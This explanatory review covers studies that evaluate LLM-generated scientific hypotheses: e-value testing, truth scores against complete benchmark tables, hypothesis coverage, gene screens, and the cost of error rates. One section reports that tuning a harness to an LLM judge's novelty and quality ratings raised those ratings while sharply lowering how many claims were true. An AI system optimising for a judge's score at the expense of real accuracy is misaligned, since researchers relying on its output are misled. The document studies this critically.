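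Running many tests creates a problem. If a system ran five independent tests and accepted the hypothesis whenever any p-value was below 0.1, it would accept a false hypothesis 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply across tests:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), which for κ = 1/2 is e = 1 / (2√p)

A small p-value gives a large e-value, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which counts against the hypothesis. POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false positives. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10. Huang and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein of the immune system:

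| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein physically interacts with the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70's activity correlates with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the IL-2 pathway | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare ZAP70 variants are associated with IL-2-related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

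The published total of 30.8 fits only if the failed test counted as 0.5. The product exceeds 10 either way, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

The guarantee depends on the average e-value when there is no effect. In that case, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value 1/(2√p) averages exactly 1, and so does the product of several such e-values. A product that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 10 at most one time in ten, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. A further theorem extends this limit to a system that stops as soon as the product is large enough.

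In tests on three collections of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false ones, close to the 10% it was designed to allow, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one of the collections but took almost ten times as long. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, however, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one collection. Without the relevance check, the standard version accepted up to 34% of the false ones.

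Huang and colleagues also made the false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the datasets, which destroys every real pattern. Unshuffled data contain many patterns unrelated to the hypothesis being tested. The proof assumes that if ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, then there is no effect for any of the tests to find. But T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and produce IL-2, so the activity of both would tend to be higher in tissues with many T cells, even if neither affected the other. A test could then give a tiny p-value for a false hypothesis, and multiplying e-values would not correct the mistake.

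Even if the false-positive rate is perfectly controlled, a large share of the accepted hypotheses can be false. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and POPPER accepts 58% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones. It would accept about 6 true and 7 false hypotheses, so more than half of the accepted ones would be wrong. A laboratory might still be glad to start from the shorter list, because about 45% of it would be true, compared with 10% of the original list.

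The name POPPER is also a little misleading, because Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses, while the system tries to refute the claim that there is no effect. If it can't, it leaves the hypothesis unvalidated rather than rejected.

### Testable by template

POPPER first turns a broad hypothesis into something measurable. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, the seven-field form in the prompt did much to make hypotheses measurable and kept falsifiability scores high for all three of the study's systems. The table shows falsifiability and originality scores, both out of 10, and hit rates. Here a hit is a hypothesis that another LLM judge found to closely resemble a later paper.

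| System | Falsifiability | Originality | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads papers in batches over time | 7.86 | 4.20 | 5.8% |
| Reads all papers at once | 7.71 | 4.77 | 3.0% |
| Also labels how the field is changing | 7.84 | 5.64 | 1.4% |

Falsifiability hardly varied while the hit rate fell by three quarters, so a high testability score did not predict which system's hypotheses would succeed. The study did not test a version without the form, so the size of the form's effect is unknown.

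One of the hits completed the form but still left a lot unspecified. The hypothesis was that combining three known techniques would make the training of language models more stable. Its expected observations were smoother reward curves, fewer repetitive outputs, better results in mathematics and code, and more diverse outputs. It didn't specify how large any of these improvements should be, or whether the hypothesis would be false if only two of them appeared. A judge checking for a baseline and an expected observation would find both, but a researcher with mixed results could still argue for or against the hypothesis. Requiring a number, such as a minimum improvement on one benchmark chosen beforehand, would make the claim much easier to refute.

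The most original system also had the lowest hit rate, as would be expected if validity trades off against novelty. But this measure, like HindSight, favors conventional hypotheses, so it would produce the same pattern even if original hypotheses were true just as often.

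## Measuring truth and novelty together where every claim can be checked

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, asked models for claims about experiments that other researchers had already run in full. A program could therefore look up whether each claim was true, with no need to match hypotheses to later papers. The study measured novelty separately, by how unlikely other models rated each claim.

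### Claims about a complete table

The first set of experiments, NAS-Bench-201, is a table of 15,625 small neural networks for recognising images. Every network has the same six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations (5⁶ = 15,625). One of these operations, "none", removes the connection. The table lists every network's accuracy on three collections of images. The second set, HPOBench, covers 30,000 combinations of five settings for a simpler kind of network on three tasks.

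A claim names a change, a condition and a direction. For example, one claim is that setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring points of an image, helps less when connection 0 is "none". To check it, Yang and Shi took the 12,500 networks with some other operation on connection 2 and looked up how much the change altered each one's accuracy. They then compared the 2,500 networks without connection 0 to the other 10,000:

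d = average change where the condition holds − average change where it does not

The differences were −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three image collections. A claim counted as true only if the difference was at least 2 points in the stated direction on all three, so this one counted as false because the first difference was 0.07 points too small. This verdict is harsh because the claim is nearly obvious from the wiring. Connection 2 gets its input only through connection 0, so it has nothing to process without it.

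Combining 30 possible changes, 29 conditions for each and two directions gives 1,740 claims, of which 198 (11.4%) are true. On HPOBench, where the threshold is half a point, 41 of 296 claims (13.9%) are true. Most of the laboratory studies lacked exact base rates like these.

When Yang and Shi simply asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for ten claims about NAS-Bench-201, its claims were true 79% of the time. Part of its lead over the base rate came from favouring kinds of claim that are more often true. In about two thirds of Sonnet's claims, the condition concerned the same connection as the change, and 27.5% of all possible claims of this kind are true. Random claims with the same mix of kinds as Sonnet's would be true about 24% of the time, so Sonnet's rate was still more than three times what chance would give.

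The model may have memorized some of the answers, because both tables are public. Yang and Shi also ran a small trial on a private table, where about 3% of the claims were true. The hit rate was 40%, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results, although they do not rely on this trial.

### A score for truth beyond expectation

A hit rate of 79% would be unimpressive if anyone could have seen that the claims were true. To measure how expected each claim was, Yang and Shi had a panel of other models rate every possible claim without access to the table. Each model divided 100 points among three outcomes: the effect is higher under the condition, it is lower, or there is no consistent difference. Yang and Shi averaged the ratings and calibrated them against the truth for the whole set of claims. The score for a list of claims is

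R = Σ (T − π)

Here T is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and π is the panel's calibrated probability that it is true. Suppose a model makes three claims, the panel's probabilities for them are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are true. Then R = (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.3) + (0 − 0.2) = 0.7, which is the difference between the two true claims and the 1.3 the panel expected.

Because of the calibration, a model gains little from making the kinds of claims the panel underrates, and randomly chosen claims score about zero on average.

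Lists with very different hit rates can have the same R. If ten claims have a probability of 0.8 each and nine are true, the hit rate is 90% and R = 9 − 8 = 1. If ten claims have a probability of 0.1 each and two are true, the hit rate is only 20%, but R is still 2 − 1 = 1. Yang and Shi therefore counted a higher R as an improvement only if the hit rate was at least 0.8 times the comparison method's.

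R also depends heavily on the panel. Ten claims from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.15 on average with Claude Haiku 5.5 alone as the panel, but 1.03 with GPT-6 Astra alone. Given one true and one false claim, Haiku rated the true one higher about 67% of the time and GPT about 91%. The same claims therefore score as more surprising when the panel is less able to tell true claims from false ones. Yang and Shi did not measure whether any of the claims would surprise an expert.

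### Optimising for a judge's ratings

Developers often have no quick way to test whether research ideas are true, so many tune their systems to the ratings of an LLM judge. Yang and Shi did this to see how it would affect whether the claims were true. They had Opus propose changes to the harness, meaning the instructions and steps around the model that makes the claims. They kept a change if it raised the novelty and quality ratings from a judge, which was also Opus. They developed the harness with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, then applied it unchanged to the other models and to HPOBench.

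| Hit rate | NAS-Bench-201, plain prompt | NAS-Bench-201, optimised | HPOBench, plain prompt | HPOBench, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 89% | 35% |

The judge's combined ratings, on a scale from 2 to 20, rose by less than two points, while the hit rates fell by 46% to 68%. On the private table, the hit rate fell from 40% to 3%, which is no better than chance.

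The optimised harness banned claims whose condition is on the same connection as the change, and claims whose condition leaves the changed part unused, like the claim about connection 2, because "experts find them obvious". These are also the kinds most often true. The base rate is 27.5% for the first kind, 17.3% for claims whose condition removes another connection, and 6.7% for all other claims. Claims in this last group made up 3% of Sonnet's claims with the plain prompt and 74% with the optimised harness. Random claims in the harness's proportions would be true about 10% of the time, compared with 24% in the plain prompt's proportions.

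The ban can't explain the whole loss. On HPOBench, the optimised harness produced only claims outside the banned kinds, and 35% to 43% of them were true, compared with 80% to 96% of such claims from the plain prompt. The harness also favoured claims on which "an informed expert could plausibly bet on either direction", which may account for some of the gap. If a calibrated expert would bet on either direction, each direction has at most about an even chance of being right, and less if there may be no difference at all.

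The judge's ratings were informative. In 72 earlier runs, its novelty ratings were higher when the panel thought the claims less likely (correlation −0.58 with the panel's probabilities), and its quality ratings were higher when more of the claims were true (0.53). But a harness can raise the sum of the two ratings by gaining more in novelty than it loses in quality. When Yang and Shi had GPT judge the same claims, it rated the optimised ones higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons, so its totals hardly changed. A developer who looked at the two ratings separately would have had some warning.

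In the HindSight study, the ideas that Jiang's judge overrated were typically grand but vague. Vagueness can't explain the loss here, since every claim has the same precise form. Judged novelty is also a poor target because, as *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found, it is highly sensitive to the judging model, the prompt and other details.

Yang and Shi optimised only one harness for the judge, so their experiment shows that doing so can halve the hit rate but not how often it does. Measuring R would not always have revealed the problem. On NAS-Bench-201, the optimised harness raised R by 0.88 for Sonnet and by 1.04 for GPT, although only 26% of GPT's claims were true. The panel had also doubted many of the false claims, so these lowered R only slightly.

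### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

A second harness came from a search that rewarded claims for being both true and unlikely according to other models. Sonnet first drafts 30 claims. A separate prompt then instructs it to keep ten that it considers at least 55% likely to be true but expects other models to rate below 50%. Yang and Shi compared this with a plain prompt for ten claims and with other ways of choosing ten from 30 drafts. Subtracting R from the number of true claims gives the number that the panel expected:

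| Method (Sonnet, NAS-Bench-201) | True claims out of ten | Expected by the panel | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt for ten claims | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.32 |
| Draft 30, keep the ten likeliest | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.91 |
| Draft 30, keep ten by the rule | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.87 |

The two-step method raised R by 1.77 over the plain prompt and the hit rate from 79% to 83%. The higher hit rate amounts to less than half an extra true claim per list, so most of the improvement in R came from choosing claims that the panel considered less likely. Keeping the ten most likely claims gave almost the same hit rate as the rule. On this table, Sonnet could make claims that were less expected without being wrong more often, despite the theoretical reasons to expect a trade-off. Of the claims it kept, 20% were outside the two easy kinds, and 77% of these were true,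 compared with 6.7% of all claims outside those kinds.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. If only the variation between runs counts, the 90% interval is 1.30 to 2.25. But only 93 of the 240 claims from the 24 runs were distinct, and a few repeated claims had a large effect on the result. If the claims are also treated as a sample, the interval widens to 0.38 to 3.30. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the improvement is only 0.07, although removing the largest contributors is bound to shrink it.

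The claim about connection 2 made the largest contribution. The plain prompt often produced it, and the panel gave it a probability of 0.97, but it was false by 0.07 points. The two-step method scored better partly because it avoided this claim, which most researchers would have called right. Avoiding false claims accounts for 0.73 of the 1.77 improvement in R, and most of those claims were false by similarly small margins. Yang and Shi therefore repeated the analysis with thresholds of 1 and 1.5 points, which make the claim about connection 2 true. The improvement in R fell to about 1.1, but nearly all of it came from true claims that the panel had not expected.

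The result holds for all seven panels that can be formed from Haiku, Opus and GPT, with R rising by 1.26 to 1.82. Using Sonnet's own ratings, collected separately, is a harder test, because Sonnet might have information about the table that the other models lack. With those ratings R still rose by 1.25, but the interval that treats the claims as a sample runs from −0.49 to 2.93.

It is also unclear why the rule works, since Sonnet doesn't seem to have followed it. In its separate ratings, Sonnet gave 27% of the claims it kept and 45% of those it dropped a probability of at least 55%. Only five of the 24 replies mentioned other models, and one of those five included "I did not estimate how other models would rate them".

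Yang and Shi chose this harness after seeing 19 evaluations, then confirmed the result in new runs. They tested the full method with only one model on one table. When they applied the same rule to claims that GPT had already made, R was 1.08 higher than with the most likely claims on NAS-Bench-201, but 0.23 lower on HPOBench.

### A faulty score and misleading experiments

Yang and Shi wrote down their criteria before each of the study's 17 stages, which protects against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but the measure they used in the early stages was faulty. They asked the panel only for the probability that an effect was higher under the condition, and subtracted this from 100% to get the probability for "lower". If a model gave "higher" a 25% chance, "lower" 5% and "no difference" 70%, the subtraction would give "lower" a probability of 75%, so a true claim that the model had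 rated very unlikely would look expected. More than half of the true claims on both tables are "lower" claims, and none of them could count as surprising.

This mistake produced a false discovery that passed several planned tests. Yang and Shi had let models design 100 small experiments and read the results before making claims. The Claude models appeared to find more surprising truths, but much of the increase came from their making more "higher" claims. After an outside audit pointed to the problem, the researchers collected new ratings for all three outcomes. The apparent benefit disappeared in three of the four comparisons and was inconclusive in the other. Opus later showed a benefit on NAS-Bench-201 when GPT joined the panel.

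On NAS-Bench-201, the experiments lowered Sonnet's hit rate from 79% to 45%. Each experiment changed a single network, which might respond differently from most others, but Sonnet often generalised from it. When the results contradicted Sonnet's earlier ratings, 24% of its claims were true, compared with 56% when they agreed.

GPT made better use of the results. Its R was higher when it saw the real results than when the researchers shuffled them among the experiments or left them out, so it was responding to what the experiments showed. But its hit rate on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 69% to 50%. On HPOBench, asking GPT to write 40 claims and keep the ten most likely worked just as well with about two thirds of the computation.

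Yang and Shi also tried harnesses with separate innovator and critic roles and with ideas retrieved from other fields, but none clearly beat the plain prompt. Most had only eight runs, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### Finding every explanation that fits

Across its 24 runs, the two-step method produced 68 different true claims (34% of the 198 in the table), and the plain prompt produced 41 (21%). A model with a high hit rate can therefore still leave out many true claims, which matters when several explanations fit the same observations and the model proposes only one of them.

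Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured this with puzzles in which a program can list every explanation that fits. In one of them, the model sees from above which squares of a grid hold stacks of blocks, and has to propose how high each stack is. With three stacks of one to three blocks each, 3³ = 27 arrangements fit the view. If M explanations fit and the model makes N proposals, the three measures are

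validity = proposals that fit / N

uniqueness = different proposals / N

recovery = different proposals that fit / M

Suppose 20 explanations fit and a model makes 20 proposals. Eighteen of the proposals fit, but they include only nine different explanations, and the two that don't fit differ from each other. Validity is 90%, uniqueness is 55% and recovery is 45%.

GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study but no longer current, recovered 98.8% of the 27 arrangements. When there were 125 possible arrangements, all its proposals still fit, but it recovered only 75.2% of the arrangements. In a puzzle about which factors cause which others, all its proposals fit again, and it recovered 71.2% of 160 explanations.

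Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to models returning to a few favourite answers. If a model draws hypothesis h with probability p(h), and the draws are independent, the expected recovery after N draws is

(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

A model that gave 99% of its probability to ten of 125 hypotheses would find at most about 11 of them in 125 draws and at most 20 in 1,000. Even a model that gave all 125 equal probability would repeat itself, finding 1 − (1 − 1/125)¹²⁵ = 63% of them in 125 draws, which is less than GPT-5 found. GPT-5's result is therefore disappointing only if the model could see its earlier answers and avoid them. The paper's formulas include those answers in the model's input, but its text also describes the draws as independent.

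In the hardest puzzle, models had to find logical formulas that relate a trait in two parents to the same trait in their offspring. GPT-5 recovered 48% of them, and no model found any of the formulas with four or five logical operators. Changing the randomness of the output or tripling the number of proposals did not reliably help. Prompting for each level of complexity in turn improved recovery for four of the seven models but lowered it for the other three, including GPT-5.

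These missing formulas may matter less than they seem to. Each parent either has the trait or lacks it, so there are four combinations of parents and only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of offspring. After one observation, eight patterns remain, but in one example the researchers counted 40 formulas that fit, so many of them must predict the same offspring in every case. Those formulas might describe different mechanisms, but no further observation of the same kind could tell them apart.

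Chen and colleagues also used real data on six yeast genes. They listed every logical hypothesis that fitted what happened when biologists deleted the genes singly and in pairs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found all of these hypotheses, while three other models, including Claude Opus 4, found none. For the strongest models, at least, this fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the loss of coverage persists on real data. Deleting one pair of genes together killed the cells, and this result ruled out far more hypotheses than the result for any other pair. A researcher with a full list of hypotheses can look for such an experiment first, much as the robot Adam did.

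### From tables to laboratories

Biology also has some complete tables of experimental results. In a genome-wide CRISPR screen, researchers disable nearly every gene in turn and record which ones affect the cells. A model can then choose genes without being shown the results, and a program can look up whether each one affected the cells.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose 640 genes in each screen of more than 18,000. In a screen for genes that affect interleukin-2, it found about 59 of the 654 hits. About 91% of its choices were not hits, but random choice would have found only about 23. In another screen it found about 32, no better than chance. The model did just as well when the researchers replaced the results of earlier rounds with random ones, so it was relying on prior knowledge.

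Newer models do better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20 screens, in each of which they chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol found 4.8 times as many hits as expected by chance, about a quarter of all the hits. Some of this advantage requires no language model, since picking the genes that had most often been hits in earlier screens found 2.9 times as many as chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.7 times as many with the results of earlier rounds and 4.4 times as many without them, so it learned something from the results but depended mostly on prior knowledge. Within each screen, the models kept to a fairly narrow range of biological pathways. Edwards and colleagues got the best result, 5.7 times chance, by having a language model choose the genes for three rounds and a program trained on more than 1,300 earlier screens choose the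 rest.

Optimising for a judge seems likely to do harm in laboratory science too, though perhaps not to the same degree. The harm arose because the judge rewarded claims that looked unlikely, which could happen in any field. A system for finding new uses for drugs might learn to exclude any drug whose close relative already works, since experts would find such a candidate obvious. If Robin had learned to do this, it would have excluded ripasudil. In a laboratory, months might pass before anyone noticed that fewer hypotheses were succeeding.

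Drafting 30 hypotheses and keeping ten is much less certain to help a laboratory. Claims about NAS-Bench-201 concern averages over thousands of networks, so they involve almost no measurement error, and they don't propose a mechanism that could be wrong. Laboratory results are noisier and also depend on thresholds, as with GPT-4's drug pairs. CRISPR screens could be used to test the approach fairly cheaply. A panel of models could rate every gene in a screen that was not yet public, and another model could draft 30 genes and keep ten, either by the rule or by choosing the likeliest. The comparison would show whether the rule still finds unexpected hits without losing accuracy when the data come from living cells.

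## What an error rate costs in early-stage research

Hit rates in the main studies range from 9% to 79%, excluding one case with a single hypothesis. The table compares the studies.

| Study and model | What counted as correct | Who chose what to test | Number checked | Hit rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, GPT-4 | No test; the researchers judged how interesting the ideas were | Nobody | 0 | None | Unknown |
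| Yin and colleagues, five models | Battery kept at least 60% of its capacity | Models, then experts | 9 additives | 67% | Unknown |
| Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, GPT-4 (first round) | Drug pair scored above both positive controls | GPT-4 | 12 pairs | 25% | Unknown |
| Guan and colleagues, Co-Scientist | Drugs for the target blocked scarring in organoids | Co-Scientist | 3 targets | 67% | 0 of 2 targets chosen by a scientist |
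| Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist | Main hypothesis matched an unpublished result | Scientists, who chose the question | 1 hypothesis | 1 of 1 | Unknown |
| Ghareeb and colleagues, Robin | Drug made retinal cells swallow more beads | Robin and its LLM judge | About 15 drugs | About 20% | Unknown |
| Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos | Experts supported the interpretation | Researchers, who chose three reports | 19 statements | 58% | Unknown |
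| Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reviewers scored effectiveness after the work was done | Chance, within chosen topics | 24 ideas | No rate; average score 4.1 out of 10 | 4.8 for experts' ideas |
| Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4o from memory | Later papers reported the relation | The benchmark supplied the pairs | 1,073 relations | 66% | 41% for a fixed answer |
| Yang and Shi, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A complete table showed the effect | The model | 10 claims per run | 79% | 11% |
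| Gupta and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Disabling the gene affected interleukin-2 | The model | 640 genes | 9% | 3.6% |

### Why the rates have no useful average

The four studies, which covered additives, drug pairs, liver targets and eye drugs, produced 14 hits in 39 laboratory tests, or 36%. Averaging their four hit rates gives 45% instead, because the study with three targets then counts as much as the one with 15 drugs. The pooled rate also depends on the definition of a hit. It rises to 41% if every GPT-4 drug pair with a score above zero counts, and falls to 28% if only pairs scoring above 10 do. All of these figures combine results from separate studies, so none is the hit rate of a system that anyone could use.

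Comparing each rate with its base rate can reverse the order. GPT-4o's 66% on relations between genes, chemicals and diseases was 1.6 times the score from giving the same answer every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 9% in the gene screen was 2.5 times what random choice would have found, a larger relative improvement despite the much lower hit rate. These ratios can't be averaged either, because their maximums differ. A perfect model could reach only 2.4 times the 41% base rate on the relations task, but 28 times the base rate in the gene screen.

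### How often people are right

Most of the laboratory studies lack a base rate for how often human scientists' hypotheses are correct, though that is where it matters most. Nobody records every hypothesis that scientists test, and journals publish few of the failures, so estimates of it are indirect.

The best-known argument that it is low comes from the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), he calculated how often a positive result is correct. The answer depends on the prior probability π, the test's power (the chance that it detects a true effect) and its false-positive rate α:

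share of positive results that are correct = power × π / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, most positive results are correct only if the prior is above 1/17, or about 6%. Ioannidis argued that many fields test hypotheses with low priors in small, low-powered studies. He also allowed for bias, meaning choices in analysis and reporting that turn would-be negative results positive. In one of his examples, an exploratory study has good power, there is one true relationship for every ten false ones, and bias turns 30% of the would-be negatives positive. Only about 20% of the study's positive findings are then true.

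Ioannidis assumed these priors rather than measuring them. Jager and Leek (2014) collected p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals and estimated that only 14% of the reported positive results were false. Ioannidis rejected the estimate, partly because the p-values researchers report in abstracts are not a fair sample.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues tried to estimate the priors of psychology hypotheses, meaning the probability that each was true before the first study. Psychologists traded on whether published findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the studies, and the final price of each bet served as a probability. The researchers used these prices to calculate the priors, which had a median of 9% and ranged from 0.7% to 66%.

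The prior probability inferred from a market price depends heavily on the original study's assumed false-positive rate. Suppose traders give a finding a 55% chance of replicating, and a replication succeeds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The hypothesis then has a (0.55 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 59% chance of being true, or odds of 1.43 to 1. If the original study had a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, its positive result multiplied the odds by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so the odds before the study were 0.089 to 1, a probability of 8%. But if the researchers had tried several analyses and reported the best, the false-positive rate might have been 20%. The result would then have multiplied the odds by only 4, and the same market price would imply a prior of 26%.

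A more direct count comes from registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of these reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some registered reports repeated earlier studies, so the 44% isn't purely a rate for new ideas. Still, with a prior of 9%, only about 12% of tests should give positive results. The human base rate in psychology could plausibly be anywhere between these figures.

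In cancer biology, which is closer to the drug studies, Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 influential papers. About 40% of the originally positive effects replicated on most of the five criteria used, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. These findings had already passed one test and been published, so the share of untested ideas in the same field that are correct must be lower, unless many true effects failed to replicate for technical reasons. Among the hits in the table, GPT-4's drug pairs and Robin's eye drugs passed a first test in one laboratory, and published results from experiments of that kind have often shrunk or vanished when repeated.

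This evidence suggests that a high error rate is normal in early research, but it doesn't measure how well a biologist would have done in place of GPT-4. The liver study's comparison with one scientist's two choices, though small, is therefore more useful than any general figure.

### The price of a correct hypothesis

If a test costs $2,000 and is never wrong, a laboratory pays an average of $2,000 divided by the hit rate for each correct hypothesis, which is $8,000 at a hit rate of 25% and $40,000 at 5%. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and when true hypotheses are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the hypotheses that pass. The next table shows the results of testing 100 hypotheses with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, then repeating the test on those that passed.

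| | Prior of 25% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses among 100 | 25 | 5 |
| True ones that pass | 20 | 4 |
| False ones that pass | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 84% | 46% |
| Share still correct after a second pass | 99% | 93% |
| Total cost per true hypothesis that passes twice | $15,500 | $68,000 |

At a prior of 5%, more than half of the positive results will be false. Repeating the test on the nine or so hypotheses that passed removes nearly all the false ones and costs only about $17,500, on top of the $200,000 already spent.

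Repeating a test works only if the second test can go wrong for different reasons than the first. Bias is harder to remove than chance error. If bias turns one in ten results that would otherwise be negative into positives, the share of positive results that are correct after the first test falls from 84% to 65% at the higher prior and from 46% to 23% at the lower one. A second test with the same bias will let many of the same errors through. For example, a drug that makes cells swallow more bacterial beads but not more retinal debris would pass Robin's test every time.

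The harm from a given error rate also depends on how many tests a laboratory can afford. A laboratory that can afford only ten will find no true hypothesis about 6% of the time if each hypothesis has a 25% chance of being true, and about 60% of the time if each has a 5% chance. A company that can run 1,000 tests will almost always find at least one at either rate. An error rate that the company can tolerate can therefore ruin a doctoral student's project.

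Whether a hypothesis is worth testing at all depends on what it would be worth if true. With a perfect test, the expected gain is

p × V − c

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is correct, V is its value if it is, and c is the cost of the test. At $2,000 a test, a hypothesis with a 5% chance is worth testing if its truth would be worth more than $40,000. A laboratory that can run only one more test faces a stricter condition, because it must also give up the next-best hypothesis. If both tests cost the same, one with a 5% chance must be worth more than ten times as much as one with a 50% chance. A new class of drug might easily be worth ten times a small improvement to an old one. But novelty alone doesn't make a hypothesis that valuable, and a surprising fact about small image-recognition networks may be worth no more than an expected one.

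The savings from using a model depend on the laboratory's usual hit rate. If that rate is 10%, the laboratory pays $20,000 for each correct hypothesis. A model that raises the rate to 25% saves $12,000 per correct hypothesis, even though three out of four of its hypotheses are wrong. Running a cheap check before the expensive one also helps. A filter that performed as well as POPPER did in its trials would raise a list's hit rate from 5% to about 28%, but it would also discard 42% of the true hypotheses.

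### A box that is wrong half the time

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a box that generates scientific hypotheses. Half are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He argues that the box would be the most valuable object in the world, since people would only have to test its output. He guesses that this would still hold if only 10% or 1% of the hypotheses were true, and thinks that even 0.1% seems pretty good. He concludes that "the bottleneck is in Einsteins", because someone else would have tested Einstein's theory if Arthur Eddington had not done so during the eclipse of 1919.

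Alexander's argument is about people. Isaac Newton discovered the law of gravity and also spent years looking for codes in the Bible, and physicists could use the law without wasting time on the codes. Alexander concludes that because original ideas are much rarer than the ability to judge them, one excellent idea should be enough to make a thinker worth reading, however many bad ones come with it.

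Testing hypotheses can be worthwhile even if only 0.1% of them are true. At $2,000 a test, that rate means spending $2 million per true hypothesis, which would be a small price for a discovery as important as relativity. Those 1,000 tests would also produce about 50 false positives and, on average, less than one true positive. But two more rounds of testing, each limited to the hypotheses that passed the previous round, would leave a list that was about 80% correct, provided that the errors were independent. The extra rounds would add only about 50 tests.

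The consequences of errors look different in Alexander's other example, asking the box for cancer cures and testing them all on rats and volunteers. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 proposed cures would fail, and some of the burden would fall on the volunteers who took them.

A larger difficulty in applying the argument to language models is that Alexander assumes every true hypothesis is as valuable as relativity. GPT-4's best drug pairs killed slightly more cells than the stronger drug alone, and Robin's ripasudil hypothesis was close to published work. Hits like these can be useful, but they don't justify 1,000 tests each. A system that occasionally produced something far better could still justify a very high error rate, but we couldn't tell this from its hit rate, which counts trivial and great hits equally.

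Alexander also hopes that the false ideas will be obviously wrong, so that readers can reject them quickly. But a language model writes its false hypotheses as fluently as its true ones. Spotting GPT-4's mistake about itraconazole, for example, takes some knowledge of biochemistry. If an error looks right, researchers have to run a full test to find it, instead of relying on an expert to catch it in a minute.

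Alexander concedes that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas, that is a reason to suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth, however good it seems. This restates Ioannidis's point about low priors. A reader who used to make the same argument as Alexander replied that it neglects vetting. Researchers build on claims without re-examining each one, so they need to know whose claims are safe. Alexander mostly agreed. For a language model, the objection has little force as long as its hypotheses go straight to someone who will test them, but it becomes serious if they reach the literature untested and other models retrieve them as background.

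### Better tests or more candidates

Drug companies have found testing hard, though Alexander treats it as the easy part. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though the underlying science and technology improved enormously. Drugs were also more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s.

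Their explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between how candidates do in a test and how useful they are in patients. They modelled the search for a good drug as a series of decisions based on imperfect tests. They found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can matter as much as a tenfold or even 100-fold change in how many candidates a company can screen.

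A simplified version shows why. Suppose that candidates' true usefulness and their test scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them, and that a company picks the highest scorer out of N. Measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, the expected usefulness of its pick is

ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected height of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 candidates m is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is 3.85.

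| Correlation of test with usefulness | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

Screening ten times as many candidates raises the result from 1.62 to 1.93, about the same gain as raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. If the company screens ten times as many but the correlation falls to 0.4, it ends up with a worse drug than the original screen would have found. In a very large screen, more of the top scorers are candidates that happen to suit the test.

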